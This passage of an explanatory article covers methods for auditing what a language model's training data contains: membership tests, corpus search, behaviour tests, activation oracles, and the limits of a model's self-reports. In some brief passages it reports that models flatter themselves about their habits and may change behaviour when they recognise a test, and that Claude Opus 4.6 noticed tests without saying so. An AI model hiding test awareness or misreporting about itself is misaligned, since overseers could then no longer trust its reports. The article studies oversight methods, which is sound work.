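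The choice of comparison sentences can also make a test look better than it is. The OLMo-2 models predicted the original more easily than its edited version in over 90 per cent of pairs. But the difference was about the same whether the original had occurred once or a hundred times in the training data, so the models were probably responding to how well the author's word fitted the sentence. When Nik Khah compared the famous lines with plain modern sentences instead, the AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.94.

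These tests may work better on larger models, which memorise more. In the largest model he tested, with 13 billion parameters, the gap between original and edited sentences did grow with the number of copies. This result also depends heavily on the 12 famous lines.

Most outsiders can't look up a commercial model's probabilities, so Ravichander and colleagues designed a test that needs only the model's answers. They hide a surprising word in a passage and ask the model to fill it in. In one example, the hidden word is "hexagon" in the phrase "you're basically a hexagon". A model that supplies the word has probably seen the passage.

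When this test flagged a passage of fiction as memorised by GPT-4, it was right about 82 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for a test that had GPT-4 continue the text. However, the passages counted as memorised came from popular books, and those counted as not memorised came from books published after GPT-4's cut-off, so the test may do worse on an obscure older book. On newspaper articles, it was right only 55 to 70 per cent of the time, depending on the version.

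Even a word-for-word continuation doesn't prove that a text was in the training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that models could complete passages that researchers had filtered out of it. Whether such a text counts as "in the data" depends partly on how one treats near-copies.

### How many alarms are true

Suppose an auditor lists 1,000 properties that a corpus might have, such as containing medical records or relying heavily on one website, and the corpus has 5 per cent of them. Suppose also that when the auditor asks about each property, the model reports 80 per cent of the real ones and wrongly reports 10 per cent of the others.

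| | Model reports it | Model denies it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property is real | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Property isn't real | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms are true, or about 30 per cent. False suspicions far outnumber real ones, so even a low rate of false alarms produces more false alarms than true ones. Still, the auditor can find 40 of the 50 real properties by checking 135 items instead of 1,000. The denials are useful too, since only 10 of the 865 denied properties are real, or about 1.2 per cent.

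The share of alarms that are true depends heavily on the share of passages that are memorised. Ravichander and colleagues' fiction test was right about 82 per cent of the time when about half the passages counted as memorised. One version caught 64 per cent of those passages, which implies a false alarm rate of about 13 per cent. If the error rates stayed the same but only 5 per cent of passages were memorised, about one alarm in five would be true.

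The example also assumes that the model is equally accurate about good and bad properties. If it tends to give flattering answers, as many models do about their habits, it might report only 20 per cent of the real problems and 2 per cent of the imaginary ones. Of the 29 alarms, 10 would then be true, or about 34 per cent. This is slightly better than before because the model would also raise few false alarms. But it would deny 40 of the 50 real problems. About 4.1 per cent of the properties it denied would be real, hardly less than the 5 per cent before the auditor asked.

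A second check can help if it makes its mistakes independently of the first. If it has the same error rates as in the first example, it will confirm 32 of the 40 true alarms and only about 10 of the 95 false ones, so about 77 per cent of the confirmed alarms will be true. Asking a model the same question again may not help, because it will probably make the same mistakes. The second check should therefore use a different kind of evidence.

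### Other ways to find out

The most direct check is to search the corpus. OLMoTrace, a tool built by Liu and colleagues, takes a reply from an Olmo model and finds stretches that appear word for word in the model's 4.6 trillion tokens of training data. It keeps the longest and most unusual ones, about one for every 20 tokens of the reply, and shows up to ten source documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical reply.

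OLMoTrace misses paraphrases, and because it starts from the model's output, it can't reveal data that the model never repeats. An auditor looking for such data would have to search for it directly. Both kinds of search require the full corpus. A developer could offer auditors a similar search without publishing the data, but the auditors would have to trust that the index was complete.

Measuring behaviour requires only access to the model. Qian and colleagues recommend measuring it for forecasting tests, where researchers can check what a model knows about each period before deciding which events to use. But an auditor has to know what to test for and can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations or that the model changes when it recognises a test. Measuring behaviour also doesn't show which data caused it or whether post-training changed it.

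A newer approach translates a model's activations into text. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a model, called oracles, to answer questions about the original model's activations. They add these activations to the oracle's own at marked places in a prompt, then ask a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The training used about a million examples. In some, the oracle answered questions about a model's instructions, and in others it predicted the text around the activations.

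They then tested the oracles, without further training, on fine-tuned versions of the original models that contained hidden information. Some of these models had been trained to give hints about a word without using it. The oracle identified the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals.

Another test is closer to asking about training data. The researchers fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people, gave the models only a person's name, and asked the oracle about details such as the person's favourite food. The oracle was right about 14 per cent of the time for the open models and 35 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked directly, the fine-tuned open models answered over 80 per cent of open-ended questions correctly. For facts that a model will state when asked, asking the model was much more accurate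 than asking the oracle. None of these tests included a question about frequency.

Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracles often guess wrongly and don't express uncertainty. An oracle may also reconstruct the original model's input text and answer from that, without using any other information about the model. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that this makes the oracles hard to evaluate.

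Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model recognised that it was being tested but didn't say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee a true description, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

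Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, which describes Anthropic's research plans, that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly.

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss |
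|---|---|---|
| Asking | Access to the model | Anything the model can't or won't report |
| Statistical test for a text | Usually the model's probabilities | Most texts with few copies |
| Searching the corpus | The full corpus | Paraphrases and effects on the model |
| Measuring behaviour | A suspicion and many trials | Rare behaviour and its cause |
| Translating activations | The model's internals | Anything not active at that moment |

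### Leads or evidence?

One position is that self-reports are an easy way to get leads. GPT-5 was nearly always right about the facts it claimed to know, and asking a model a question takes far less work than searching trillions of tokens. Training can also improve self-reports, as it has for models' reports of their own preferences. On this view, developers should train models to report on their data, measure how often the reports are wrong, and use them to decide what to investigate.

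The opposing view is that every report needs an outside check. A few words in a prompt can change the year a model states, and a developer can teach it any cut-off date during post-training. Anyone who relies on the model's answer is then relying on the developer the audit is supposed to check. Qian and colleagues conclude that neither a model's statements nor its developer's cut-off date can guarantee that a forecasting test is free of known outcomes.

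These positions are compatible as long as somebody checks the leads. They differ over whether an overseer can later trust a model without checking because it reported accurately in tests. That trust would require error rates measured on open corpora or planted statistics to hold for a secret corpus, and nobody has shown that they do. There is reason to doubt it, because training on self-reports has often improved only answers to similar questions.

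For now, an auditor can use self-reports to decide what to check first. A researcher can also drop a test question when the model claims to know the answer, since wrongly dropping a few questions does little harm. Keeping a question because the model denies knowing the answer is much riskier. A denial is also not proof that a book was absent from the training data, nor is a stated date proof of when the data end. Answering those questions requires a search of the corpus. For a closed model, an auditor would have to ask the developer to run the search or let an independent auditor do it.
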